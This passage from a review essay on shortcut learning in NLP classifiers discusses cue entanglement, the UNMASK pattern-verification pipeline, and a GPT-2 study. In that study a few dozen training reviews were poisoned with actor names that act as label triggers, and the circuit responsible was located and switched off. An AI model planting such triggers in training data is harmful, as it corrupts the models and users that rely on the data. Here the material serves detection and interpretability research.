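Singh concludes that a cue does harm when it becomes aligned with the label, and treats the speaker labels as the harmless case. The accuracy figures only partly support this, because a cue with low entanglement can evidently still be a shortcut. With speaker labels in 99% of the training data, Llama did 30 points worse on sentences without speaker labels than on sentences with them. The corresponding gap for word overlap was 15 points, even though overlap was more entangled.

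Singh also penalized entanglement during training. This raised accuracy when the cue was absent for capitals and word overlap, but not for speaker labels. That result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the alignment matters. However, the four gains, in two models with two cues each, were all exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence. Each also comes from a single random seed, so the result needs repeating.

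### Following a name through GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a planted shortcut from the words to the label by changing parts of the network. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive. Names in 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72, were enough for GPT-2 to learn the shortcut. Replacing the original actors' names in positive test reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. Using the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%.

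To find the parts responsible, the researchers used path patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the review with the planted name.
2. Run it again with a random name of the same length, and store what every part of the network computes.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the output of one part with its stored value.

If the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" changes, that part carried information about the name. The parts that mattered most were three attention heads near the end of the network, one in layer 11 and two in layer 10. (Each attention layer has several heads, which independently copy information between words.) Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads because the information they copy pushes the answer directly towards a label.

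They then patched the parts that feed into these heads. The most important was the feed-forward block in the first layer, which processes each word separately. They propose that this block looks up features of the name, and that the label heads later read those features and shift the answer.

Patching only this route into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest must come through other routes.

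Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole text. In a review that mentions Morgan Freeman and then says that the writer "dozed off", the vectors for his name can't reflect the later phrase, because GPT-2's vectors depend only on earlier words. But this limit applies to every word in GPT-2, including the genuine cues, and the final answer still draws on the entire review. It may be more accurate to say that the label heads treat the name much as a word-presence model would, by adding a contribution that later words can outweigh but not revise. BERT reads in both directions, so it could revise that contribution, and nobody has shown that its shortcuts use the same mechanism.

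The researchers turned the finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each head with a large effect on the answer, it multiplies the attention a word receives by the label information the head would copy from it, then adds up the results:

score of word i = Σ over heads (attention to i × label information copied from i)

Suppose a head gives a name 60% of its attention, and copying fully from the name would move the answer 5 units towards "negative". The name's score from that head is then 0.6 × 5 = 3. Wang and colleagues used attention alone, which would give a word with the same attention a score of 60% even if it had no bearing on the label.

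In a test, scores from the new method and LIME separated planted names from random ones better than scores from integrated gradients. The new method left a wider margin between the two groups and needed only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. The new method has a weakness with text that the model processes properly, because a network can combine the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, which would then get the high score.

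Switching off the label heads gave the strongest evidence that they caused most of the errors. The average accuracy GPT-2 lost to a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while its accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than a point. Nearly all of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where the name still lowered accuracy by 11 points. A natural cue that the model learned from thousands of texts may be harder to remove.

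### From a candidate pattern to a verified one

To use path patching, a researcher must already suspect a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate both finding and testing cues with a pipeline called UNMASK, which can also look for patterns that involve several words. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Because each pattern is code, UNMASK can apply it to every example, and repeating the check on the same example gives the same result.

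For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The program then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, corrected for the number of tests, and kept only the patterns whose association replicated in another part. It selected the ten best.

GPT-4o edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, which tested whether a model used that pattern. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model labeled the edited pair without being told the intended label. Human editors usually change the label and check whether the prediction follows, but here the label stays the same, so the prediction of a model that ignores the pattern should barely change. A pattern counted as verified if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on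 average, with p below 0.01.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
| High overlap as a share of all words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
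| "Never", "nothing" or similar in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "All", "no" or similar in both, negative in one only | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
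| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

Most of the nine verified patterns are versions of word overlap or negation, so they don't amount to nine separate shortcuts. When several patterns occurred in one example, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what the pattern contributes by itself.

The conclusion in the last row is also weaker than it looks. Removing "always" with "never" lowered BERT's probability about as much as removing a negation did, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. That was too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, so BERT may use the pattern even though the test failed to show it.

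The edits may have exaggerated some effects. A person checked 50 of them and found that five had shifted the correct label from entailment or contradiction towards neutral. If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label and BERT's predictions changed accordingly, its average probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 points even if it used no shortcut. Such label changes can't explain the length pattern, which is tied to the neutral label. They also can't easily explain the three patterns verified only for BERT, since RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and its probabilities fell by less than 3 points.

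On film reviews, UNMASK found patterns such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", but none passed the verification step. Removing them while preserving the verdict lowered BERT's probability by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, because the task is about sentiment words. The result also fits the view that BERT responds to the sentiment a review expresses rather than to particular words. A word-presence model might well have failed, because it can have small weights for the words a rewritten review uses to express the same opinion.

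Verification shows that a model depends on a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is spurious. The largest effect on the toxicity data, about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are genuine cues even if a model shouldn't need them to recognise abuse. UNMASK also can't find a cue that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as the imitation of Hemingway's style that misled BERT and the Llama models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

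Ravuru and Srivastava also used these lines of code to form the balanced groups on which they retrained the output layer. This helped with toxicity but not with MultiNLI, where BERT lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy and became no more robust. Its predictions changed 62% less in response to the edits, but this can also happen when a model becomes less confident in all its predictions.

Changing the whole network worked better. A version of product of experts that gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. Both models did worst on hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch of the premise but don't follow from it. BERT's accuracy on these rose from 1% to 19%, and RoBERTa's from 30% to 40%.
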